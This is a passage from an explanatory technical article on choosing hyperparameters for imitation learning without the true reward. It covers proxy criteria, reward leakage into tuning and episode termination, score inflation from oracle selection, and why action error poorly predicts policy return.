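# Choosing hyperparameters for imitation learning when the true reward is hidden

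## What does tuning an imitation learner require when no reward is observed?

Imitation learning trains a controller, called a policy, from demonstrations of a task, without a reward signal. Engineers use it for tasks that are easier to demonstrate than to score. Driving is the usual example, because a person can demonstrate good driving but would struggle to write a formula that rewards it. The quality of the trained policy depends heavily on hyperparameters, the settings a person fixes before training, such as the learning rate and the size of the network. Someone therefore has to choose among the policies that different settings produce. Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error to maximise a reward, and the same reward can rank the finished policies. Imitation learning assumes that no reward is available, although many papers tune on one anyway. In *Hyperparameter Selection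 for Imitation Learning*, Hussenot, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2021) asked what could replace the reward for choosing hyperparameters.

### Policies, returns and demonstrations

Imitation learning uses the vocabulary of reinforcement learning. At each time step the environment is in some state s, which for a simulated robot might be the positions and velocities of its joints. The policy π maps that state to an action a, or to a probability distribution over actions. In an example from *Apprenticeship Learning* (Hussenot, 2022), an action for a robot with eight degrees of freedom is a list of eight numbers between −1 and 1. The environment then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action, and a reward function r(s, a) assigns a number to the step. An episode runs from a starting state until it reaches a terminal state, for example when the robot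 falls over, or a time limit.

The return is the sum of the rewards over one episode. Textbooks such as Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2025) generally multiply later rewards by a discount factor, but imitation studies tend to report the plain sum. For example, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, ran each policy for 50 episodes and averaged the undiscounted returns. They also normalised the scores so that a random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 1, which makes tasks with different reward scales comparable. A policy that outperforms the expert scores above 1. "True reward" will mean the environment's own reward or success signal, which is assumed to be unobserved in the imitation setting.

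A demonstration is a recorded episode of an expert's behavior, a sequence of states and actions s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, … with no rewards. The expert may be a person, but in benchmark studies it is often a policy that researchers trained on the true reward. Demonstrations are usually few; Orsini and colleagues gave their learners 11 per task.

### Three families of algorithm

Behavioural cloning treats imitation as supervised learning. It uses the demonstrations to train a network to predict the expert's action from the state. For continuous actions, it can minimise the squared difference between the predicted action and the expert's. For a policy that outputs probabilities, it can minimise a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another. Training uses only recorded data, so the policy need not act in the environment until training is over. The settings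 to tune are those of any supervised network: learning rate, depth and width, weight decay, dropout, and length of training. The best-known weakness of behavioural cloning appears only when the policy runs. A small mistake leads to a state slightly off the expert's path, where the demonstrations offer less guidance, so further mistakes become more likely and, as Hussenot describes it, the errors compound.

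Adversarial imitation learning runs the policy in the environment and trains it alongside a discriminator, a classifier that outputs D(s, a), the probability that a given state–action pair came from the expert. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy on a reward built from D, which is higher for behaviour the discriminator classes as expert. Policy and discriminator updates alternate. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), the original version, uses the reward −log(1 − D), while adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) uses log D − log(1 − D). Orsini and colleagues note that if all episodes have the same length, maximising these rewards amounts to minimising different divergences between the expert's and the policy's distributions over state–action pairs. Murphy explains that matching these distributions makes sense because reward depends only on state and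 action, so a policy whose distribution is close to the expert's collects a similar long-term reward. When episode lengths vary, these rewards introduce a bias. GAIL's reward, for example, is always positive, so a policy can earn more by prolonging the episode. Discriminator-Actor-Critic (DAC) offsets this by adding an explicit "absorbing" state for finished episodes. It also reuses stored experience, which reduces the number of environment steps needed. Adversarial methods have many settings, and Orsini and colleagues varied 57 of them in their widest experiment.

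Primal Wasserstein Imitation Learning (PWIL) also trains a policy by reinforcement learning on a constructed reward, but it has no discriminator. Its reward is based on the Wasserstein distance, which is the least effort needed to turn one distribution into another, where effort is the amount of probability moved times how far it moves. Computing the Wasserstein distance exactly is awkward during an episode, so PWIL minimises an upper bound obtained by greedy matching. At each step, it pairs the policy's new state and action with the nearest expert pairs not yet used up in that episode, and gives a higher reward the closer they are. This avoids adversarial training between two networks, which is unstable and hard to optimise. PWIL still leaves two coefficients in the reward to set, as well as all the hyperparameters of the underlying reinforcement learning algorithm.

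### The selection problem

A configuration is one complete setting of an algorithm's hyperparameters. Training with it produces a series of checkpoints, which are policies saved during the run. Later checkpoints are not always better, so a modest search over 25 configurations with 20 checkpoints each leaves 500 candidate policies.

Call the candidates π₁, …, πₙ, and write J(π) for the expected return of π under the true reward. J is well defined, but the practitioner cannot compute it. The task is to find a score S(π), computable without the true reward, such that

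J(π̂) = maxᵢ J(πᵢ), where π̂ is the candidate with the highest S.

Any score S used this way is a proxy criterion. For an error or a distance, where lower is better, S is its negative. The standard for judging S is oracle selection, which chooses by J itself. Paine, Paduraru and colleagues (2020) point out in *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* that choosing a policy does not require a precise estimate of its value. A score could be wrong by a factor of ten on every candidate and still select perfectly if it kept them in order. Even the full order isn't strictly necessary, since only the top candidate gets used.

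Paine and colleagues also distinguish selection, which picks from a given set of trained policies, from tuning, which includes the strategy for searching over settings. Separately, someone who will deploy the chosen network needs a score for that one policy, but someone who will retrain with the chosen configuration needs to know its average performance over random seeds, because two runs with identical settings can produce quite different policies.

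The options for S depend on what the practitioner has access to. In the most restricted case, the practitioner has only recorded demonstrations and cannot run any policy, but can still compare the actions that candidate policies output for recorded states with the expert's. Offline reinforcement learning, which learns from logged data without interacting with the environment, faces a similar restriction. Paine and colleagues had some success there with fitted Q evaluation, which estimates a policy's value from the log. However, their logs contained the rewards that this method needs to fit, and demonstrations contain none.

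When interaction is possible but no reward is observed, one can still perform rollouts, which are runs of the policy in the environment or on a robot. One can then compare the states the policy visits with the demonstrations, or apply a learned reward to its behaviour. Adversarial imitation and PWIL already need this access for training. Hussenot and colleagues argue that selection should follow the same rules as the algorithm's intended use, which for these methods means that it may use rollouts but not the true reward.

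Sometimes a person or a sensor can also judge a few episodes as successes or failures. This relaxes the imitation assumption, since a success signal is a form of true reward. Hussenot and colleagues give reasons not to count on it: the signal may not exist, it may cost too much, and a careless metric or a biased rater can bias the choice of policy. Where the signal does exist, which algorithm does better can depend on how many policies can be run and scored. *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work* (Kurenkov and Kolesnikov, 2021) calls this number the online evaluation budget. It reanalyses results on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, assuming that the practitioner tests randomly chosen policies and keeps the best. With one test, behavioural cloning had an expected return of 1,794, against 1,773 for CQL, an offline reinforcement learning algorithm. With 30 tests, CQL reached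 2,832, while cloning, which had only three configurations in the data, stopped at 2,179.

Another option is to tune on a related task whose reward is known. This requires no score on the target task, but it assumes that settings that work well on the related task also work well on the target task.

### Why a validation set is not enough

In supervised learning, practitioners usually choose hyperparameters by training each configuration on part of the labelled data and keeping the one with the lowest error on the rest. This works because the held-out examples come from the same distribution as those the model will be used on, the model's outputs do not change which example comes next, and the measured error is the quantity of interest or close to it.

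One can hold out demonstrations for validation, but they contain only states the expert reached. A deployed policy reaches states that depend on its own earlier actions, and, as Murphy points out, a policy with low error on the expert's distribution can have a large error on its own. Agreement with the expert is also different from return. Suppose that episodes last 1,000 steps, mismatches with the expert are independent, and any mismatch makes the robot fall. A policy that matches the expert on 99.9% of steps then completes about 37% of its episodes (0.999 to the power 1,000), while one that matches on 99% completes almost none. If the robot can instead recover from every mismatch, both policies may complete every episode. Each policy's validation score is the same in both cases. The score might still rank policies usefully, but only a comparison with true returns can establish that.

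Validation also leaves fewer demonstrations to train on, and demonstrations are hard to collect. In their locomotion tasks, Hussenot and colleagues trained on 11 trajectories and kept five for validation, nearly a third of the total.

### How to judge a proxy

To test whether a proxy works, researchers take benchmark tasks with a known true reward, hide that reward during selection, and then use it to score the result. Paine and colleagues, for instance, ran every candidate for 100 episodes to obtain its actual value. Three measures are common in these tests.

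Rank correlation here means Spearman's coefficient, which is the ordinary correlation between the n candidates' ranks by the proxy and their ranks by true return. Without ties, it equals 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a candidate's two ranks. It runs from −1 (reversed order) through 0 (no monotone relation) to 1 (same order).

ROC-AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is a less demanding test of a proxy. It requires dividing the candidate policies into good and poor at a threshold, which Hussenot and colleagues set at 75% of the expert's performance. ROC-AUC is then the probability that a randomly drawn good policy gets a better proxy score than a randomly drawn poor one. Random scoring gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

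Selection regret is the true return of the best candidate minus the true return of the candidate chosen, or maxᵢ J(πᵢ) − J(π̂). Paine and colleagues use a more general version, regret@k, which is the true return of the best candidate overall minus that of the best among the k candidates with the highest proxy scores. It suits a practitioner who can test k policies in the real environment.

These measures can disagree sharply. For example, two proxies might rank five policies with normalised returns from 0.2 to 1.0 as follows, where 5 is the most preferred.

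| Policy | True return | Rank by return | Rank by proxy A | Rank by proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 5 | 3 | 5 |

Each proxy misplaces two policies by two ranks, so Σd² is 8 in both cases and the rank correlation is 1 − 48/120 = 0.6. But proxy A ranks policy 3 first, for a regret of 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4, while proxy B ranks policy 5 first, for a regret of 0. Picking one of the five at random would also give an expected regret of 0.4, so proxy A is no better than chance for choosing a single policy, despite a correlation that many readers would call respectable. ROC-AUC does separate the two proxies here. With the threshold at 0.75, policies 4 and 5 are good, and proxy A orders four of the six good–poor pairs correctly (0.67) while proxy B orders all six correctly (1.0). Proxy A does better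 if the practitioner can test more than one policy, with a regret@2 of 0.2 and a regret@3 of 0.

Spearman's coefficient penalizes a swap among bad policies as much as a swap among the best, whereas regret evaluates only the selected policy. But regret alone is not enough. Because it rests on one candidate per selection, a poor proxy can score zero by luck, and a stable estimate takes many repeated selections. *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which tested selection methods on a simulator of sepsis treatment, reports both measures because regret shows whether the proxy finds the best policy, while rank correlation and top-k regret indicate whether it can narrow the field for a second stage of testing.

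All of these figures depend on the candidate set. Hussenot and colleagues' raw set of policies was highly imbalanced, so they rebalanced it to spread returns evenly before computing rank correlation and ROC-AUC. An even spread includes many clearly bad policies, which are probably easier to tell from good ones than two decent policies are from each other. Regret is relative to the best candidate, so if every configuration in the search was bad, a proxy can have zero regret and still select a useless policy. It therefore helps to read regret alongside the true return of the chosen policy.

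## How does the hidden reward enter tuning, and how much does it raise reported scores?

Imitation researchers mostly test their algorithms on simulated tasks that have a reward function, because they need one to report how well the policies did. This means they can also see the return while they tune. Using it to tune a method that is presented as not needing it is reward leakage. Hussenot and colleagues wrote in 2021 that most of the imitation literature treats the reward as available for choosing hyperparameters, and they pointed out the contradiction. Someone who had the reward could train a policy on it directly, or combine it with demonstrations, which is a different problem called reinforcement learning with demonstrations.

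### Where the reward gets in

The hidden reward enters tuning most directly when researchers use it to choose a configuration. *SynIL* (2026) presents a method for learning offline from imperfect demonstrations, which includes a network that estimates a reward. The paper compares this method with behavioural cloning and with IQL, an offline reinforcement learning algorithm, and describes the settings of all three as "hand-tuned to achieve the highest performance for each algorithm". One parameter of the reward-estimation stage, η, was also adjusted "to achieve the highest correlation with the true reward", which nobody with only demonstrations could compute. Tuning η this way may have done little harm, since the same value (0.05) was used for both benchmarks. But one horizon is 200 steps on the first benchmark and 20 on the second, and the reward network's learning rate differs tenfold between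 them.

Some papers do not make clear which score guided the tuning. *Towards Generalisable Imitation Learning Through Conditioned Transition Estimation and Online Behaviour Alignment* (2026) uses Optuna, an automated search tool, "for all hyperparameter searches", but the passage that introduces Optuna does not name the search objective. The same passage explains that the results omit accuracy at predicting actions because high accuracy "does not necessarily translate into a high reward for the agent". The objective was therefore probably return, though this is an inference. *RIZE* (2025) reports tuning experiments on a single task, Ant-v2 (a simulated four-legged robot), with five seeds. They show that one of the method's two adjustable reward targets has to change very slowly or training becomes unstable. The discussion does not name the score used to choose the settings, so it is hard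 to tell whether someone without the reward could have found the same ones.

The true reward can also enter later, through early stopping, when someone picks a checkpoint by its true score. Freymuth, Becker and Neumann (2021) did this partially in *Versatile Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Cumulative Rewards*. On a toy task with a known target distribution, they reported the average of the best evaluated iteration and the final one, "to account for instabilities in the training and evaluation". Their score was a divergence from the true distribution, so identifying the best iteration required knowing that distribution. Averaging the two iterations halves the advantage that the best one has over the final one.

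The hidden reward can also enter tuning when settings are chosen separately for each task. Ni, Sikchi and colleagues (2020), in *f-IRL*, compared their own method, which learns a reward by matching the expert's distribution of states, with an adversarial method called f-MAX. On Ant, Hopper and Walker2d, f-MAX worked with a reward scale of 0.2, a gradient penalty of 4.0, a replay buffer of 200,000 steps and normalised observations (each state coordinate rescaled to a common range). On HalfCheetah, they "found it only worked" with a scale of 2.0, a penalty of 2.0, a buffer of 20,000 and no normalisation. They do not say which score they used to decide what worked, although they judged the finished policies by true return. Either way, they had to compare outcomes on each task to learn that normalisation was needed on three robots and harmful on a fourth, since the demonstrations alone give no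 obvious hint of this.

Ni and colleagues describe their procedure in enough detail to show some less familiar ways the hidden reward enters tuning. They trained the imitation algorithms on the expert's best trajectories, which had to be identified by ranking trajectories by return. For the reinforcement learning part of f-IRL, they reused the settings that had trained the expert on the true reward. They also tested whether a learned reward could teach an Ant with two disabled legs to walk. In the main result, f-IRL returned 141.1 and MaxEnt IRL, an older method, returned 145.5. An appendix reports 232.5 for f-IRL, using up to 50 demonstrations and only the best random seed, but leaves the other methods' numbers unchanged. Because the number of demonstrations and the choice of seed changed together, we can't tell how much of the increase came from picking the seed.

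Using the true return to choose among algorithms also raises the reported score. f-IRL has three variants, each minimising a different divergence. With one demonstration on Ant, they reached 0.82, 0.77 and 0.63 of the expert's return, compared with 0.54 for MaxEnt IRL. A reader who takes 0.82 as f-IRL's score is using the true return to choose the variant. The average of the three is 0.74.

Some researchers keep the true reward out of tuning. Hussenot and colleagues selected configurations by proxy criteria and used the true return only to evaluate the result, in line with their view that selection should match how an algorithm is meant to be used.

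### A sweep of half a million agents

Orsini and colleagues openly tuned by return in their study of adversarial imitation, which trained more than 500,000 agents on ten tasks. Each task pairs an environment with a source of demonstrations. Five tasks involve simulated robots that walk or run. The other five involve a simulated hand that turns a pen, opens a door or hammers a nail. The door and hammer environments each appear twice, once with demonstrations from a reinforcement learning agent and once from a person.

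In their first sweep, "wide", Orsini and colleagues trained more than 120,000 agents, choosing a value for each of 57 hyperparameters independently and at random from a list. They then removed the options that did clearly worse and ran a "main" sweep of more than 250,000 agents over 43 hyperparameters. Most of their conclusions are based on this second sweep. They scored each configuration on a task by averaging the policy's environment return at ten points in training. This average approximates the area under the learning curve, so a configuration that learns quickly scores higher than one that reaches the same level late.

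To compare the options for a single choice, such as which reinforcement learning algorithm to use, the study took all the configurations with a given option and reported the 95th percentile of their scores. This is roughly the score a person would get by trying 13 random configurations and keeping the one with the highest true return, because the best of 13 exceeds the 95th percentile about half the time (1 − 0.95^13 ≈ 49%). The scores in the study's comparisons are therefore oracle-tuned scores for a modest budget.

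Many of the findings concern choices that would be hard to settle without the reward. Observation normalisation often mattered more than the choice of algorithm, but it could help or hurt. Whether to compute it from the demonstrations or from the policy's own experience also depended on the environment, as Ni and colleagues found for f-MAX. The best learning rate for the discriminator depended on the regulariser, the technique used to keep it from overfitting. With no regulariser, the best rate was 10⁻⁶, 100 to 300 times lower than the best rate for the policy. In their final comparison of regularisers, Orsini and colleagues used one set of values for everything except observation normalisation and the discriminator's learning rate, which they chose by return for each regulariser and environment.

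Which reward did best also depended on the source of the demonstrations. AIRL's did best with demonstrations from a reinforcement learning agent, and GAIL's did best with human ones. On the door task with human data, hiding the expert's actions from the discriminator worked even better. The human results come from only two environments, but if they hold more widely, settings tuned by return on the usual synthetic benchmarks may be poor choices for the human demonstrations that most applications would have. The environment's reward is also an imperfect measure of imitation here. In the door task it is highest when the door is fully open, but a person might stop slightly earlier, and a policy that copied the person exactly would then score lower.

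Orsini and colleagues also published the best value they found for each hyperparameter, and later work adopts such choices as defaults. If a researcher uses those defaults on Hopper, the result isn't reward-free, because Hopper was one of the tuning tasks and its reward helped select the values. Applying them to a new robot leaks nothing, since that robot's reward played no part in the selection.

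### Leakage through episode length

The true reward can also leak in through the rule that ends an episode, even if nobody looks at a return. GAIL's reward −log(1 − D) is never negative, so it favours long episodes, while the alternative reward log D is never positive, so the agent can avoid further losses by ending the episode early. Both biases arise because standard implementations implicitly assign a reward of zero to every step after an episode ends. The positive reward suits tasks that mainly require staying upright, and the negative reward suits tasks where the goal is to finish fast. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) write in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* that "one must have some knowledge of the true environment reward" to choose between them.

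They illustrate the problem with a small task. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal, where the episode ends. Another policy goes from 1 to 2, back to 1, and to 2 again before reaching the goal. Suppose a discriminator has trained to convergence on these two behaviours.

- The step from 1 to 2 makes up half of each policy's steps, so D = 1/2 and the reward −log(1 − D) is ln 2, about 0.69.
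- The step to the goal is half of the expert's steps and a quarter of the other policy's, so D = 2/3 and the reward is ln 3, about 1.10.
- The step back to state 1 never occurs in the demonstrations, so D = 0 and the reward is 0.

With a discount factor of 0.99, the expert collects 0.69 + 0.99 × 1.10, or about 1.78. The looping policy collects 0.69 + 0 + 0.98 × 0.69 + 0.97 × 1.10, or about 2.44, so a policy trained on this reward would learn to loop. Kostrikov and colleagues show that the expert earns more only if the reward for the first step is less than (1 − γ²)/γ times the reward for the last, where γ is the discount factor. At γ = 0.99 that limit is about 2%, but here the first reward is 63% of the last.

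AIRL's reward, log D − log(1 − D), can be positive or negative, but it tends to be negative early in training, when the discriminator easily distinguishes a poor policy from the expert. Policies then often learn to end the episode early instead of imitating the expert.

With the absorbing state from *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, the end of an episode is no longer worth zero by default. The state carries a special marker, leads only to itself, and appears in the demonstrations as well as in the policy's own data. The discriminator scores this state like any other. The return from the last real step T becomes

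r(s_T, a_T) + γ·r(absorbing)/(1 − γ),

where the second term is the learned reward for the absorbing state, summed over all later steps. In the three-state task, if D is 1/2 in the absorbing state, each step there pays 0.69. The expert arrives two steps sooner, which is worth about 1.35 and outweighs the 0.66 that looping had gained (leaving the other rewards as they were).

In five of the ten tasks Orsini and colleagues tested, episodes vary in length and longer ones are associated with better behaviour. Without absorbing states, −log(1 − D) did much better than the other rewards on these tasks, but with absorbing states the advantage disappeared. They concluded that the reward's bias had caused much of the learning. A researcher who tried the formulas and kept the one with the highest return would have picked the one whose sign matched the hidden reward, and might have credited the discriminator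 for the result.

Absorbing states still leak some information about the reward. The designer of Hopper chose to end an episode when the robot falls, presumably because falling is bad, and the absorbing state gives the discriminator that information. According to the documentation of imitation, an open-source library of imitation algorithms, the correction therefore only lets all algorithms exploit the termination rule equally. On common tasks such as CartPole, where the episode ends once a balanced pole falls, a reward-learning algorithm can succeed by learning a single bit, the sign of the reward. As evidence of bias from termination, the documentation cites a result from Kostrikov and colleagues in which GAIL reached a third of expert performance without any demonstrations.

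When episodes end early on failure, their length can leak information about the reward. To prevent this, the library's developers use "seals", a set of environments that run for a fixed number of steps, and *IMITATION* (Gleave, Taufeeque and colleagues, 2022) benchmarks the library on them. In the seals versions of Hopper, Ant and Walker, the episode continues after the robot falls, so the learner has to work out from the demonstrations that lying on the floor is wrong. By default, the library blocks GAIL and AIRL from training on tasks whose episodes vary in length, but it doesn't apply this check to behavioural cloning, which learns from single steps. The leak probably affects selection too. In standard Hopper, episode length closely tracks return, so keeping the policy that stays up longest is close to selecting by return, even though the rule never uses the reward directly.

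### How much selection adds

None of these cases shows how far leakage raises a score. A simple model gives an idea of the size. Suppose that a method's configurations have true scores that follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s, and that a proxy criterion is jointly normal with the true score, with correlation r. If a configuration's proxy score is z standard deviations above average, its expected true score is m + r·s·z, because regression to the mean shrinks the advantage by the factor r. Selection keeps the configuration with the largest z among n. Write E(n) for the expected maximum of n independent standard normal draws. The expected true score of the selected configuration is then

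m + r·s·E(n).

E(n) is about 1.16 for n = 5, 1.67 for n = 13, 1.965 for n = 25 and 2.51 for n = 100. Oracle selection corresponds to r = 1 and random selection to r = 0. Selecting with the true reward instead of the proxy therefore raises the expected score by (1 − r)·s·E(n), which is also the proxy's expected selection regret. This increase grows with the spread s, so methods that are sensitive to their hyperparameters gain the most from leakage.

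Take two methods, each tuned over 25 configurations. Method A is erratic and method B is steady.

| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score m | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Standard deviation s | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Expected score, oracle selection | 0.991 | 0.897 |
| Expected score, proxy with r = 0.6 | 0.795 | 0.818 |

A nearly matches the expert and clearly beats B when both are tuned on the true reward, but B is slightly ahead when both are tuned on the proxy. Leakage from the true reward raises A's score by 0.20 and B's by 0.08. B is the better choice when the proxy's correlation with the true reward is below about 0.68. The ranking also depends on the size of the search. With six configurations or fewer, B leads even with tuning on the true reward. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov's results on Hopper follow the same pattern, with cloning ahead after one test and CQL ahead after 30.

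Real scores fit the model only loosely. Returns often cluster near the expert's level or near zero, and a ceiling limits how much selection can add. Checkpoints from one run resemble each other, so 500 candidates behave like a smaller number of independent ones. The r in the formula is the ordinary correlation, although Spearman's coefficient is nearly the same under joint normality (0.58 when r is 0.6). A more serious problem is that a proxy's correlation may come from separating total failures from workable policies, while the proxy is of little help in choosing among the good ones. The formula then overstates the proxy's usefulness. The two methods may also have different values of r.

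### Real gains and lucky evaluations

In the model, the gain from oracle selection is real because the selected policy does perform at 0.991. Reported scores can also rise when researchers select on a noisy evaluation and then report that same evaluation, since the selected policy is likely to be a good one that also scored above its true performance by chance.

If each measured score is the true score plus independent noise with standard deviation v, the highest measured score among n candidates has an expected value of m + √(s² + v²)·E(n), but the policy behind it has an expected true score of only m + s²/√(s² + v²)·E(n). For method A with v = 0.1, the reported score is about 1.03 and the true score about 0.96. A table would then show the method beating the expert it imitates when it actually falls short. If all 25 configurations were equally good, so that s = 0, the noise alone would still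 add about 0.20 to the reported score.

Testing the chosen policy again on new episodes removes this bias but not the leakage. The new test gives an unbiased score of 0.96, but for a policy that only a search guided by the true reward would have found. Averaging over many episodes, such as the 50 that Orsini and colleagues used per evaluation, keeps v low for a single policy. When the claim is about a configuration, though, the training seed adds noise too, and more test episodes don't reduce it.

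When Hussenot and colleagues used true return for selection and early stopping, behavioural cloning clearly outscored the expert demonstrations on the pen task. They argued that this shouldn't happen to an algorithm that only tries to copy, and called it an artefact of the selection process. Their evaluations averaged returns over 50 episodes, so the excess may be due less to lucky tests than to real variation among the trained policies, some of which happened to be better than the expert.

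### Is oracle tuning a fair measure of what a method can reach?

Tuning on the true reward is defensible because a benchmark is meant to compare algorithms, and a bad proxy could make a good algorithm look bad. Oracle tuning avoids this problem, applies the same rule to every method, and measures how well each can perform when well tuned.

Tuning by the true return is defensible for some purposes. It is a sensible way to tune each variant when testing whether regularisation helps discriminators, which is the kind of question Orsini and colleagues asked. The resulting score also gives a rough upper limit on what any proxy could achieve when choosing among the same candidates.

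The score a method can reach depends on the search as well as the method. In the model, method A reaches 0.79 with five configurations and 0.99 with 25. Failure under oracle tuning can also depend on more than the method. Ni and colleagues reported that AIRL performed poorly "even after tremendous tuning", reaching 0.19 of the expert's return on HalfCheetah. The AIRL implementation benchmarked by Gleave and colleagues returned 3,444 on their version of that task, against 3,465 for the expert. The comparison isn't controlled, because the two groups used different code and different experts, and Ni's group restricted the learned reward to depend on states alone. Still, a gap that large suggests that a poor result after heavy tuning may come from the implementation or the range searched.

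The claim of equal treatment is even weaker, because giving every method the same oracle helps the method with the wider spread more. In the example above, this is enough to reverse the ranking. Oracle tuning would preserve the ranking if the methods had similar spreads, if one method's lead were large, or if good proxies existed for all of them. Tables of oracle-tuned results usually include none of the quantities needed to check this. Any researcher who has run a sweep already has the data to report m and s for each method, but estimating the correlation r requires experiments that compare a proxy with the true return.

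## Does error on the expert's actions predict how well a policy performs?

Action error, the gap between a policy's actions and the expert's in held-out demonstrations, is the easiest proxy criterion to compute because it needs no rollouts. Validation loss is the policy's own training objective computed on the same demonstrations. The two are the same quantity for some policies, but for diffusion and flow-matching policies, which now control many robot arms, one can rise while the other falls.

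### What each score compares

Suppose the held-out demonstrations contain N steps. At step i the expert took action aᵢ and the policy outputs âᵢ. The two usual action errors are

mean squared error = (1/N) Σ ‖aᵢ − âᵢ‖²

mean absolute error = (1/N) Σ |aᵢ − âᵢ|

where the absolute differences are summed over the coordinates of the action. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, note that absolute error gives less weight to large mistakes. A policy that is off by 1 at every step scores 1 on both measures. A policy that is exact on nine steps out of ten and off by 10 on the tenth also has an absolute error of 1, but its squared error is 10.

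Some policies output a probability distribution over actions instead of a single action. They are usually scored by negative log-likelihood, −(1/N) Σ log π(aᵢ | sᵢ), which is low when the distribution puts high probability on the expert's actions. For a one-dimensional Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ, each step contributes (a − μ)²/(2σ²) + log σ, plus a constant. With σ fixed, this is squared error, rescaled and shifted by a constant. If the network learns σ as well, the score also depends on the σ it predicts. If the mean is off by 0.1, the contribution is −1.8 at σ = 0.1 and 8.6 at σ = 0.02, although the mean action is the same.

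Diffusion and flow-matching policies generate an action by starting from random noise and refining it over several steps. To train a diffusion policy, the algorithm mixes a demonstrated action a with noise ε to get x = αa + βε, where α and β set the noise level. The network predicts ε from x, the state and the noise level, and the denoising loss is the mean squared error of that prediction. Flow matching mixes the two as x = (1 − t)ε + ta, with t between 0 and 1. Its network predicts a − ε, the direction from the noise to the action, and is also trained with a mean squared error loss. Both losses average over all noise levels, and neither compares the policy's final action with the expert's. Cowling (2026), in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, describes them as scores for repairing a deliberately corrupted demonstration.

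### How small errors compound

All of these scores use the expert's states, so they miss how errors compound once the policy runs. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the episode length. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the result with its assumptions. Let T be the number of steps in an episode, and let ε now stand for the probability that the policy picks a different action from the expert, averaged over the states the expert visits. The theorem uses costs between 0 and 1 per step. Written for rewards in the same range, it becomes

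J(π) ≥ J(expert) − T²ε.

Until its first mistake, the policy is in the same states as the expert, so the chance that it makes a mistake during the episode is at most Tε. After the mistake, it may be in states the demonstrations never covered, and in the worst case it loses one unit of reward on each remaining step, for a loss of at most T. Multiplying the two bounds gives an expected loss of at most T²ε.

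For an episode of 1,000 steps and an error rate of 0.1%, the bound allows a loss of 1,000, the entire available reward. To guarantee a loss of no more than 100, the policy would have to differ from the expert on at most one step in 10,000. Errors do compound this severely in some problems. Ross and colleagues cite a sequence-prediction example in which a model has an error rate of ε when given the correct previous output. When it uses its own outputs instead, their formula gives about 29 expected mistakes over 100 steps for ε = 1%, rather than the one mistake the error rate alone would suggest.

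The bound improves if ε is the policy's error in the states it reaches itself. The loss is then at most uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the loss if the expert takes over right after it. When the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small and the loss grows only in proportion to T. But measuring this ε requires the expert's actions in states that the policy reached, which a fixed set of demonstrations doesn't contain.

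The theorem has two weaknesses as a guide to selection. It gives only a lower bound on return, so two policies with the same ε can have returns anywhere from that bound to the expert's return, or higher than the expert's. It also counts every action as either right or wrong. A policy with continuous actions almost never reproduces the expert's numbers exactly, so its ε is close to 1 and the bound is too low to be useful. A small squared error doesn't solve this, because the theorem requires a loss at least as large as the right-or-wrong loss, and squared error can be smaller.

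The effect of a small action error depends on how the environment responds to it, which varies from state to state. *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (2026) tested whether such errors grow or die out during robot manipulation. A predictor using only camera images and the robot's readings of its own position distinguished states where errors grow from states where they die out, with a ROC-AUC of 0.63 to 0.94 where there was enough data. It was much worse at predicting how fast an error would grow. Plain action error weights both kinds of state equally, which is one thing corrected versions try to change.

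In two recent papers, policies that often or closely matched the expert's actions still performed badly. In *Where to Look* (2026), a model that had to steer towards a target viewpoint matched the expert's action on 72.1% of steps but succeeded in only 9.4% of episodes, each about 30 decisions long. If every mismatch were fatal and independent of the others, it would have succeeded about once in 18,000 episodes. Many of its mismatches must therefore have been harmless, but the match rate doesn't distinguish these from the fatal ones. In *When to Ask for Help* (2026), a robot policy reproduced held-out movements of up to half a metre to within centimetres but failed in every episode. Within 23 steps, its errors had fed back into its inputs until it commanded a position the arm couldn't reach.

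The direction of the errors matters too. Suppose one policy moves 10 cm too far left at every step, and another alternates between 10 cm too far left and 10 cm too far right. Their squared and absolute errors are identical, but after 20 steps the first is two metres off course, while the second has never been more than 10 cm away. Codevilla and colleagues make this argument about steering, and they found in a driving simulator that two models with identical prediction error could differ dramatically in how well they drove.

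### Neighbouring checkpoints can differ sharply

Compounding errors also make it hard to choose a checkpoint. In *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise*, Block, Foster and colleagues (2023) cloned experts on five simulated walking and running tasks under conditions that should have made imitation easy. The experts and the physics were deterministic, the policy network was the same kind as the expert's, and on Walker2d the learner had 1,000 demonstrations of 1,000 steps each. Validation loss fell smoothly during training, but return fluctuated sharply, even between policies one gradient step apart.

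To find the cause, Block and colleagues took a good checkpoint and moved its weights slightly in the directions of two random training updates. The validation loss barely changed, but the return varied erratically from one nearby policy to the next. Neither new training data at every step, larger networks, nor standard regularisation removed the swings. They concluded that noise in each training update slightly alters the actions, and that the robot's dynamics amplify the difference over a long episode. Smaller learning rates and larger batches helped but slowed training. Keeping an exponential moving average of the weights helped with almost no extra computation.

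If return depends on differences between checkpoints that are too small to show up in the validation loss, no amount of extra validation data will identify the good checkpoints. Averaging the weights narrows the differences among checkpoints, so a poor choice lowers return less.

### When several actions are equally good

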